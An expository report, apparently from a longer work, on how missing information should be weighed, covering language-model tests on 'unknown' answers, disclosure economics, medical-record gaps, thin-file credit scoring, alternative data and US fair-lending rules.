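A model can err by answering "no" when the source can't support it (*over-closure*) or "unknown" when the source settles the matter (*under-closure*). The two items in each pair have different correct answers, so a model that always gives the same answer will be right on half of the items but on none of the pairs. The table shows the results without an explanation of the rule, and with the rule plus an instruction to reason step by step.

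| Model | Prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

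Without the rule, all three models were more likely to infer too much from an absence than too little. Telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with the other. For Qwen, adding this instruction to the rule cut over-closure from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised under-closure from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

The models did worst when the wording only implied that a source was partial, as "highlights digest" does. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 16 percent of these cases, Haiku in 22 percent and Gemma in 7 percent. The models were right more than 90 percent of the time when the wording implied a complete source. Min and colleagues also asked the models to write down what the question and the source each covered before deciding. When the decision was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the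 source.

The pattern held for real documents. Min and colleagues took titles from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and asked about two collections at once. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku answered "unknown" 98 percent of the time when it saw one complete collection, but 28 percent when it saw a selection of titles from both. All three models are small, so the results don't show how larger ones would do.

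CROWN-QA allows only two answers, but a partial source can change a probability without settling the question. Suppose 5 percent of applicants have a court judgment against them. If a register lists 90 percent of judgments at random, the likelihood ratio for not being listed is 0.1, and an unlisted applicant's chance of having a judgment falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it lists only 20 percent, the ratio is 0.8 and the chance falls only to about 4 percent. A lender therefore needs to know roughly how complete the register is, and a label such as "partial" is too vague for that.

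A system that reads documents also has to notice when something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were gone. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Marking where each removed line had been raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. These models are now old, but the result supports writing "not stated" in a case file rather than leaving the field out. Jev's higher risk ratings for applicants whose occupation was "not stated" are a reason to test how that marker affects a model's output.

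### Silence as a choice

Economists have a general argument that silence is a sign of bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet, but can't lie. A buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three".

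The same reasoning applies to borrowers. Suppose five people have default probabilities of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and each can prove theirs for free. If none of them do, the lender can only assume the average for each, 7.8 percent. The safest borrower therefore gains by disclosing. The average among the remaining four is 9.5 percent, so the 3 percent borrower discloses too. The average among those still silent rises to 11.7 percent, then to 15, until only the riskiest borrower is silent and the lender knows it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

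Experiments have found that unravelling often stops partway. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, although complete unravelling would have led them to reveal both. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders benefited from hiding bad news.

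*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) added a choice about which evidence to show. Senders knew the true state and held $N$ pieces of imperfect evidence about it, of which they could show at most $K$. The receiver tried to guess the state, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. $K$ was 1 or 3, and $N$ was $K$, 10 or 50. When senders could show everything they had, they often hid the unfavourable pieces. When they had more than they could show, they hid little and showed the most favourable pieces. Receivers became more sceptical as $N$ grew but still guessed too high, by similar amounts whether the evidence was hidden or selected.

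A minority of senders, however, withheld favourable evidence when the true state was bad, apparently because they did not want to mislead anyone. Their silence was informative even though they had favourable evidence to show.

These findings support the lender up to a point, since people left to their own judgment seem to give silence too little weight. But every sender in Farina and colleagues' experiment had evidence, and the receivers knew how much. The technician has no American credit history to reveal, and a lender that sees only an empty file can't tell this from concealment. In Milgrom's version of the argument, the buyer is extremely sceptical only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the seller is withholding something. A credit record from the technician's home country may exist, but obtaining and translating it costs money, and the lender may have no way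 to verify it.

We can calculate the default risk of applicants who show no record, even when some of them have none to show. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants have a record. For 480 of them it is good and they default at 2.5 percent, while for 120 it is bad and they default at 20 percent, so the average for the 600 is 6 percent. The other 400 have no record and also default at 6 percent. If everyone with a good record shows it and everyone with a bad one claims to have none, 520 applicants show no record, of whom 48, or 9.2 percent, will default.

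Missing credit information raises an applicant's estimated risk here, but to far less than the 20 percent that full unravelling would imply. The 400 people with no record are rated as riskier than they are because the lender can't distinguish them from the 120 who are hiding one. A lender that can tell the groups apart, for example by asking the bureau directly whether a file exists, would put the 400 at 6 percent and the 120 at 20 percent. Its database therefore needs separate codes for "the bureau has no file" and "the applicant refused a credit check".

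Selection can also hurt people with little evidence. If each applicant may attach one reference, someone with ten to choose from will look better than an equally reliable applicant who has only one. A lender that rewards voluntary documents without asking how many the applicant had to choose from will favour people with long histories.

### Newcomers and cheap identities

A person with no recorded history might have a bad one under an earlier name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for internet communities, where creating a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up the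 past choices made under any name.

When names are permanent, players can safely trust newcomers. They cooperate with anyone who has no bad record and punish known cheats, so cheaters lose more than they gain as long as they expect to stay for a while. This no longer deters cheating if players can change names freely, because a cheat can collect 2 points, take a new name and be trusted as a newcomer in the next round.

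One solution is for established players to cheat every newcomer for one round, and for newcomers to accept it. Someone who cheats and then changes names gains 1 point now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, so they lose 2 points to gain 1. Honest newcomers also lose 2 points in their first round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than this one. They call the distrust of newcomers an "inherent social cost" of easy identity changes.

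The result depends on people being able to change identities easily. It describes a new seller account on an auction site quite well, but a borrower whose passport and Social Security number the lender has checked can't easily come back as someone else. Friedman and Resnick note that changing identity outside the internet is complex. For a borrower with a verified identity, the part of their model that applies is the one with permanent names, where trusting newcomers works.

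Immigration complicates this, because an immigrant's American credit file starts empty whatever their credit history in other countries. Someone who left unpaid debts abroad would look exactly like the technician. But moving to another country is much harder than opening an email account, so few people are likely to do it just to get a clean file. A lender worried about this could ask for the foreign record.

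Friedman and Resnick also looked for ways to let players trust newcomers. An entry fee does this by making each new name expensive, but it shuts out people who would gain little from joining. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent identifier per community without revealing who they are. A lender can do the equivalent by verifying applicants' identities, so that a short history is no longer a reason to suspect a false name.

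### Laboratory tests that nobody ordered

In hospital records, missing data often predict the outcome. A patient's file contains a blood test only if a doctor ordered it, and doctors order more tests when they are worried. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of being alive three years later, regardless of the result. The timing of a test can also be informative, because a blood test at three in the morning usually means that something is wrong. Timing and result could be compared for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

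A gap in a medical record tends to mean that the patient is healthier. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) likewise reports that testing becomes more frequent as the disease gets worse.

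Suppose doctors order a test for 60 percent of the patients who will die within three years and 10 percent of those who will survive. Then 40 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second will have no test. The likelihood ratio for having no test is 0.44, so its absence lowers an estimated 5 percent risk of death to 2.3 percent.

This works only as long as a blank reflects a doctor's decision. At a clinic with no laboratory, nobody has the test, the ratio is 1, and a model trained at the hospital would wrongly lower its risk estimate for every patient. A patient's tests may also be in another hospital's files. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) points out that data from a single site may lack critical events because the same person can receive care at several institutions. And a patient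 who can't afford to see a doctor has few tests however ill they are. A model that takes a short record as a sign of health could give that patient low priority for care. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) warns that biases in how hospitals collect data may worsen health inequities in this way when medical AI learns from them.

In the hospital cases, the reason for the gap is known, because someone with medical training looked at the patient and chose not to order a test. The lender often doesn't know why data is missing, and the technician's lack of a credit file doesn't reflect anyone's judgment about the technician.

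### Whether a gap predicts and whether it is fair to use it

Suppose a lender has checked all of this and finds that a missing file still doubles the odds of default among otherwise similar applicants. Whether the lender may count the missing file against the technician is a separate question that can't be answered with better data.

The lender can argue that someone has to pay for the extra defaults. If it ignores the gap, it will charge all its borrowers more, and they didn't cause the gap either. It can also argue that ignoring gaps rewards concealment. If the lender in the earlier example put every silent applicant at 6 percent, the 120 people with bad records would get much better terms than they should.

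On the other side, the technician did nothing to cause the gap and can hardly fill it without first getting credit. The higher estimate comes entirely from other people's behaviour. This objection can't rest on group statistics alone, because a prediction from late payments also uses other people's default rates. But a late payment is something the applicant did, or at least something that happened to their own account.

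The lender may already count facts that people didn't choose, such as a low income after a layoff, but a low income makes it harder for that particular person to repay. An empty file doesn't reduce the technician's salary. Earlier borrowers without files could have defaulted more often because they lacked practice in managing debt, which might affect the technician too, or because of some unrelated trait. The lender has a much stronger case for a penalty if it can show that lack of practice was the reason.

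The cause of the gap also matters. An applicant who refuses to let the lender see an existing file has chosen to withhold the information and can end the penalty by agreeing, but an applicant whose file the bureau has attached to someone else's name hasn't made that choice. In Michigan, people who never saw the MiDAS questionnaire got the same fraud finding as people who saw it and ignored it. A system that stores only a blank can't treat such people differently.

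Missing data that predicts an outcome can also be a proxy for something a lender must not use. If the two groups in the job-tenure example had differed in country of birth instead, the missing file would again have been informative only because of the group difference. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by national origin. A lender that left country of birth out of its model but kept the missing-file indicator would still be partly using it, and the indicator would look like a valid predictor in every accuracy test. Some insurance rules allow a penalty for missing data if the insurer proves a link to risk, but an indicator like this one could meet that requirement too.

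## Credit applicants with little or no history

In December 2020, about 7 million American adults, or 2.7 percent, had no credit record. Another 9.8 percent had a record but no score. Kambara and Luce published these estimates for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in June 2025. They also lowered the estimated share of adults with no credit record in 2010 to 5.8 percent, from the widely cited 11 percent that the Bureau had reported in 2015.

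| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| No score because the record is too old | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| No score because the record has too little in it | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The Bureau can't directly count people without a credit record, so it subtracts the number of records from the census count of adults. Anyone whose record is missing from its sample is therefore counted as having none. The sample behind the first estimate left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, which made the estimate too high. The Bureau also made a smaller mistake that lowered the estimate, by counting people as having a record when their file showed only that a lender had once enquired about them. Fixing that mistake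 alone would have raised the estimate to 12 percent, but restoring the omitted records as well brought it down to 5.8 percent.

Most of the people affected moved from "no record" to "no score", so the correction hardly changed the share of adults who had a score. The later fall from 5.8 to 2.7 percent is a real change, since both figures come from the same method. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), published a month after the correction, still applied the uncorrected percentages to the 2023 population and estimated that 50 million adults had no score. The 2020 shares imply about 33 million.

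These adults lack scores for different reasons. A retiree who paid off a mortgage years ago may have a record too old to score, while the hospital technician has no record at all. Earlier research found that people without scores were disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups, but Kambara and Luce have not yet updated the breakdown by group. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, English and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 20 million people. At age 25, 94.3 percent of those whose parents were in the top fifth by income had a credit record, compared with 90.1 percent of those from the bottom fifth. Among those with a record, the two groups' average scores differed by 110 points.

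### No score, a noisy score and a low score

A lender may refuse an applicant because there is no score, because the score is an unreliable guide to that applicant, or because it is low. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, use a model that makes the difference clear. A score $s$ equals the applicant's true risk $\theta$ plus an error $u$:

$$s = \theta + u.$$

A score is noisy if $u$ tends to be large. A lender that knows how noisy the score is should not take it at face value, but should average it with the typical risk $\mu$ of similar applicants. Leaving out the lender's other information, the best estimate is

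$$\hat\theta = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{h_s}{h_s + h_0}.$$

Here $h_s$, the precision of the score, is 1 divided by the variance of $u$, and $h_0$ is 1 divided by the variance of true risk among applicants. Risk is in log-odds, as in the logistic regression above. With no score, $w$ is zero and the estimate for every applicant is the average risk.

Suppose the average applicant has a 10 percent chance of default, and one applicant's true chance is 2 percent. The score happens to be exactly right, but the lender cannot know that.

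| What the lender has | Weight on the score | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Precise score ($h_s = 4h_0$) | 80% | 2.8% |
| Noisy score ($h_s = h_0$) | 50% | 4.5% |
| No score | 0% | 10% |

A lender with a threshold of 3 percent would approve this applicant only on the precise score. But better information would count against a high-risk applicant. Someone whose true chance of default is 30 percent would appear to have an 18 percent chance on the noisy score.

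A low score can be accurate, in which case more data about the applicant will confirm it, or it can result from a short credit history. *Alternative Data* (2026), a Federal Reserve overview published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, uses the term "invisible primes" for borrowers with low scores and short histories who seldom default. A count of unscored adults leaves them out because they have scores, but they face much the same problem as applicants without one.

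### How much noisier scores are for some groups

Blattner and Nelson measured this noise among people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymous consumers at TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, to property records, information about lenders and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income. They tested the VantageScore 3.0 credit score.

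Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at the applicant's other debts. They counted a default if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90 percent of applicants had at least one loan on file, and among approved applicants this measure was closely related to mortgage default. This is a form of reject inference, discussed in the next section. The measure cannot cover people with no other loans, so the findings apply to applicants with thin credit files, not those with no file.

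They measured accuracy by AUC, the ranking measure used in the JevRisk tests, on which 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805, or 7 percent lower, for minority applicants. This means that when the score ranked one defaulter against one person who repaid, it got the order wrong about 14 percent of the time for non-minority applicants and about 20 percent of the time for minority applicants. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787, or 9 percent lower, for low-income applicants.

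To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson split the error in a score into three parts. Let $f(X)$ be the usual model applied to today's credit reports $X$, $f_g(X)$ the best model for group $g$ using the same reports, and $\bar f_g(\bar X)$ the best model using ideal data. Then

$$f(X) - \theta = \underbrace{f(X) - f_g(X)}_{\text{poor fit}} + \underbrace{f_g(X) - \bar f_g(\bar X)}_{\text{poor data}} + \underbrace{\bar f_g(\bar X) - \theta}_{\text{unpredictable}}.$$

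Poor fit does not seem to be the main cause of the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson built models from 364,979 applicants and up to 219 facts from each report, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the smaller group more weight in a shared model, but neither change did much to close the gap. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in every group, so a separate model had little more to learn.

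Poor data mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Past defaults also made the score less accurate, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a severe default on file. Differences in the length and content of files explained roughly half of the accuracy gap.

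The other half was concentrated in files with no past default. Scores predicted first defaults less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, and adding records of payday loans did not help. Blattner and Nelson suggest, with some indirect evidence, that these applicants have less stable incomes. If they are right, part of the gap would remain even with long and complete credit files.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated how many more people lenders would approve if scores were equally precise for everyone. To do this, they needed to know how risky the borrowers at the edge of approval were. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more just before an examination. The default rate on those extra loans shows how often borrowers who would otherwise have narrowly missed approval fail to repay. Using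 this and other evidence, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

In the simulation, making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, from about 35 percent, and closed roughly half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants the increase was only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also led lenders to reject bad risks they had been approving by mistake.

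In another simulation, the lender had only applicants' credit scores, and the gap in wrongful rejections between groups grew. Other information, such as home equity and the ratio of debt to income, had partly made up for noisy scores, so a lender that automates decisions using the score alone could widen the gap.

These estimates come from a model of refinancing loans, not from an actual change in lending. The model leaves out changes in interest rates and assumes perfect competition between lenders. The evidence on borrowers at the edge of approval was weaker for low-income applicants than for the other groups.

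### Later evidence on noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson's credit data end in 2017. Bakker and colleagues examined a newer score, VantageScore 4.0, in 2020. Among people with a score of 650, about 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of White borrowers fell behind on a loan in the next four years. Yet among borrowers who had no later delinquencies, Black borrowers' scores were about 40 points lower on average than White borrowers' scores.

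Both results can be true because the score captures only part of the difference in repayment between the groups. It understates the average risk of Black borrowers while still underrating the reliable ones. Better data would help those reliable borrowers, but if group averages differ this much, making scores equally precise for both groups might close less of the approval gap than Blattner and Nelson estimated. Bakker and colleagues also found that differences in repayment appear soon after people first get credit in their early twenties, and suggested that these differences may be one cause of thin files later.

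Zhao and Cochran found that switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, with the same bureau data, raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. At a 3 percent risk threshold, approvals rose from 56.7 to 60.2 percent for Black and Hispanic consumers and from 69.0 to 71.5 percent for white consumers. The gap between the groups shrank only from 12.3 to 11.3 percentage points, which fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that better modelling leaves most of the disparity in place.

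### Scoring people from other records

If the problem is poor data, a lender can look for other data, such as bank transactions, rent payments, phone records and purchases. Few studies have been able to observe directly whether these data predict repayment by people the bureaus cannot score.

For *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard Mexico, a credit card company part-owned by the delivery platform Rappi. They studied 686,277 people who applied from 2020 to 2022 and had no ordinary score from the Mexican credit bureau. The company had given cards to 136,062 of them using simple rules. Chioda and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on most of those who used their cards and tested it on the rest. They defined default as being more than 60 days late.

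The AUC was 0.752. To see which data mattered, they removed one source at a time.

| Source removed | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Device type, email provider and similar traces | 0.044 |
| Delivery orders | 0.028 |
| Bureau's substitute score and any limited credit history | 0.016 |
| Score bought from phone-data companies | 0.009 |
| Census facts about the neighbourhood | 0.001 |

Filling a gap with information about other people can add little. The bureau's substitute score, for example, is based on public statistics for the area where the applicant lives, and it varied little among these applicants.

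The study's main weakness is selective labels, since repayment is known only for the applicants the company approved, about 20 percent of the total. The AUC of 0.752 therefore describes how well the model ranks people who had already passed the old rules. The model may do worse among the other 80 percent, the people a more generous policy would reach. Still, data on repayment by more than 120,000 people without a score is much better evidence than a lender's count of new approvals. In the revised paper, due to appear in the Journal of Financial Economics, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to predict profit earned about as much as one trained to predict default.

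Chioda and colleagues also tried separate models for men and women. Overall accuracy, measured by AUC, barely changed, but who got credit did change. The model for women approved 12.3 percent of the women whom the shared model rejected, and rejected 4.0 percent of the women whom the shared model approved. American lenders can't use this remedy because the law does not let them include sex in a credit score.

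Bank transactions are a more obvious source for American lenders. They show income, spending and savings, and many people without a credit score have a bank account. Zhao and Cochran cite a 2023 survey in which about 6.4 percent of adults had no bank account. Even if none of those adults had a credit score, roughly half of all adults without a score would still have an account.

Zhao and Cochran tested bank data for FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They checked predictions against actual repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Adding bank data to a logistic regression on bureau data raised the AUC by only 0.003. The table gives the share of people the model would approve at a 3 percent risk threshold.

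| Consumers | Bureau data only | Bureau and bank data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Low to moderate income | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Middle to upper income | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Recent serious credit problems | 8.5% | 9.6% |

Bank data helped some people with recent credit problems but reduced approvals among people with lower incomes. With bank data, the model approved 5.6 percent of the lower-income people who went on to default, instead of 6.7 percent, so some of the additional people it refused couldn't have repaid their loans. But a lender that adopts bank data to widen access to credit may approve fewer lower-income applicants.

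The sample contained few people with little or no credit history. Zhao and Cochran believe that bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more of them, but say they can't be certain. Their view is consistent with a FinRegLab study of small businesses, also from 2025, which found that bank data improved predictions most for owners with low personal scores whose firms were less than five years old.

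Lenders report larger benefits. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael used a lending platform's own records to compare its model with a "traditional" one, and found that the traditional model would have made rejection 70 percent more likely. That figure depends on how good the traditional model was. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* reported that a new model at the lender Affirm was approving people whom its older models would have declined, including some with no FICO score. This is a company's account of its own product, and approvals alone don't show whether the new customers repay. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, which could help someone with a thin file, but it would have no such data for the technician.

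### New gaps, privacy and pressure to disclose

Some applicants have little alternative data, too. In Chioda and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.777 for applicants who had placed at least 27 delivery orders and 0.707 for those with two or fewer. People who cook at home or live outside the delivery area give the model little data to use. About a quarter of Mexican mobile phone users had any delivery app installed in early 2023, and only 37 percent of Mexicans had a bank account, so neither delivery data nor bank data cover most people there.

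The loss of privacy is also large. The Rappi data listed every item in each order, with the time, the shop and its location, and the platform sells medicines and alcohol as well as meals. A credit card applicant might reasonably not want the issuer to know what they buy from a pharmacy. A lender can use the removal test to judge whether each kind of data is useful enough to justify the intrusion. The neighbourhood facts added almost nothing and the purchased phone score added little, so a lender could do without both. Delivery orders were more useful, but a lender could check whether order totals and dates predict repayment as well as full shopping lists do.

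Even a voluntary system can pressure people to disclose. Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng (2021), in *FinTech Lending and Cashless Payments*, describe how borrowers switch to traceable payments partly to stand out from those who don't. Firms that used more cashless payments were more likely to get a loan, and got larger loans at lower interest rates. Lenders may then become suspicious of applicants who use cash, just as silence became suspicious in the previous section's disclosure games. A shopkeeper who prefers cash for reasons unrelated to credit would then get a worse loan.

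The strength of this objection depends on what happens to applicants who decline to share. If a lender offers bank data as a second chance after a refusal, the technician can gain from sharing and gives up only some privacy. If the lender asks everyone for the data and ranks all applicants together, declining puts an applicant at a disadvantage, and some who agree will do worse than before, as the lower-income consumers in Zhao and Cochran's simulation did.

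### Digital credit in Kenya

Many adults in Kenya have no conventional financial record, so lenders often have to score them from phone records, app use and repayment of earlier small loans. M-Shwari, launched in 2012, offers small loans through mobile phones, and the wider market now lends several billion US dollars a year. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) cites research on M-Shwari in which 34 percent of eligible people took up the loans. Access made borrowers about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a loss of income.

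The Central Bank of Kenya brought digital lenders under formal supervision in March 2022, and they now have to document the basis of automated credit decisions. Kanziga and colleagues examined who would get a decision that is hard to explain. Their system adds a correction $c$ from an opaque model to the probability $p$ from a readable scorecard, and measures how much of the result comes from the scorecard:

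$$\rho = \frac{|p|}{|p| + |c|}.$$

A prediction is called opaque when $\rho$ is below 0.7. In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction. People with primary education or less were 32 points more likely to get one than people with more schooling.

Some of that difference may come from the formula. A correction of 0.05 gives $\rho = 0.5$ when the scorecard's probability is 0.05, but $\rho = 0.91$ when it is 0.5, so people with low predicted probabilities are more likely to count as opaque. The system predicted who owned a bank account rather than who repaid a loan, because no public African dataset with repayment outcomes records the same personal characteristics. The results raise a good question for Kenyan regulators, but they are not evidence about loan defaults or any lender's actual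 system.

### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific main reasons or to say that the applicant may ask for them. The lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. On the regulator's sample letter, the technician's reason would be "No credit file", and someone with a four-month-old card might see "Limited credit experience". The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that acted on a credit report to name the bureau, so that the applicant can check the file for mistakes.

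The notice doesn't have to explain how the missing credit file affected the decision. The technician can't tell from the words "No credit file" whether a scorecard deducted points, a rule refused everyone without a file, or a program failed to handle an empty field.

Alternative data make it harder for lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender whose model uses thousands of inputs may refuse someone because of a combination of purchases that is hard to describe simply. According to Zhao and Cochran, some lenders keep their models simple enough to read, others use separate software to work out which inputs mattered, and many do both. Critics doubt that such software can fully explain a very complex model.

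The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not remove the requirement that lenders give reasons, which is also in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on July 21. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test".

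The effects test let people challenge a policy that was neutral on its face but fell more heavily on a protected group. Refusing everyone without an American credit file is a plausible example, because it falls heavily on immigrants. A lender still may not refuse the technician because of national origin, but the technician can no longer use Regulation B to challenge the no-file policy for its unequal effect alone. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing such cases, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

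The new rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted its own rule against policies with unequal effects, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The lenders argue that the rule would push them to take race into account, which federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), published in September.

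## Deciding about cases with no past outcomes

A streaming service recommends films by finding people whose past ratings resemble a customer's and suggesting what they liked. It can't do this for a film nobody has rated or a customer who has rated nothing. This is called the *cold start* problem. The service can instead use facts such as the film's genre, ask the customer for a few favourites, or show the film to some people and see how they react. A bad recommendation wastes a customer's evening, and customers can still search for a film the service fails to recommend.

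Cold starts can be short when outcomes are easy to observe. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests the order in which an academic hiring committee should read CVs. The tool has no data on a new committee's preferences, so it first ranks the CVs by how well they match the job posting. The committee can judge whether a CV is relevant as soon as it reads it, and once it has marked three as relevant and three as irrelevant, the tool starts to learn from its choices. In tests on synthetic CVs, a better language model raised the correlation between the first ranking and the candidates' true quality from 0.66 to 0.80, but the better model made no difference after about two dozen CVs had been labelled.

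When a lender refuses an applicant, it can't learn whether that person would have repaid, or whether the refusal was right, unless someone arranges to observe the applicant's repayment. This is called the selective labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) contrasts lending with automated trading in crypto tokens, where the price of a rejected token keeps moving and the trader can look it up later.

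### How a lender can stay wrong about a group for ever

Suppose a lender breaks even when 10 percent of its borrowers default. Only 8 percent of immigrants without an American credit file would default, so lending to them would be profitable, but the lender doesn't know this.

1. The lender makes ten loans to people in the group, and two of them default. With a true rate of 8 percent, two or more defaults in ten loans happen about 19 percent of the time.
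2. A model trained on these loans puts the group's default rate at 20 percent.
3. The lender refuses everyone in the group.
4. A year later the lender retrains the model. All the new loans went to other people, so the estimate for this group is still 20 percent.
5. The lender checks the model against last year's loans. None of them went to the group, so the check finds nothing wrong.

The lender would soon correct the opposite mistake. If the true rate were 15 percent and all ten borrowers happened to repay, it would approve many more people from the group and see the defaults. Errors that make a group look too risky therefore last longer than errors that make it look too safe. A lender whose initial estimates are right on average across many groups will end up too pessimistic about some of them. This can happen without prejudice on the lender's part and, unlike the distrust of newcomers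 on sites where new identities are easy to create, without anyone having cheated.

A low score can also cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, estimate that among people with earlier credit problems, at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

Outside information can break the cycle. Another lender may approve the same people and report their repayments to a bureau, or a loan officer may overrule the model. Variety among applicants can also help. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulated lenders that always chose the applicants who looked best and lenders that sometimes chose others to learn about them. The lenders that sometimes chose others did better when the pool of applicants was fixed and only one got a loan each round. When new applicants kept arriving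 and the lender approved several at a time, always choosing the best-looking applicants could work better, because the newcomers supplied enough new information. New applicants can't help in this way if the lender's rule excludes everyone without a credit file, because none of the people it approves come from that group.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

*Reject inference* methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a model can learn from them as well. A proper test of these methods needs loans that a lender made without regard to risk. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of such loans from Monedo, an online lender that normally approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants but had approved some at random. The table gives each model's ranking accuracy (AUC) and the default rate among the applicants it ranked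 safest, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Default rate among those ranked safest |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Assign them outcomes using an assumed default rate for each score band | 0.804 | 24.0% |
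| Assign outcomes only to selected cases, with safeguards against bias | 0.817 | 22.1% |

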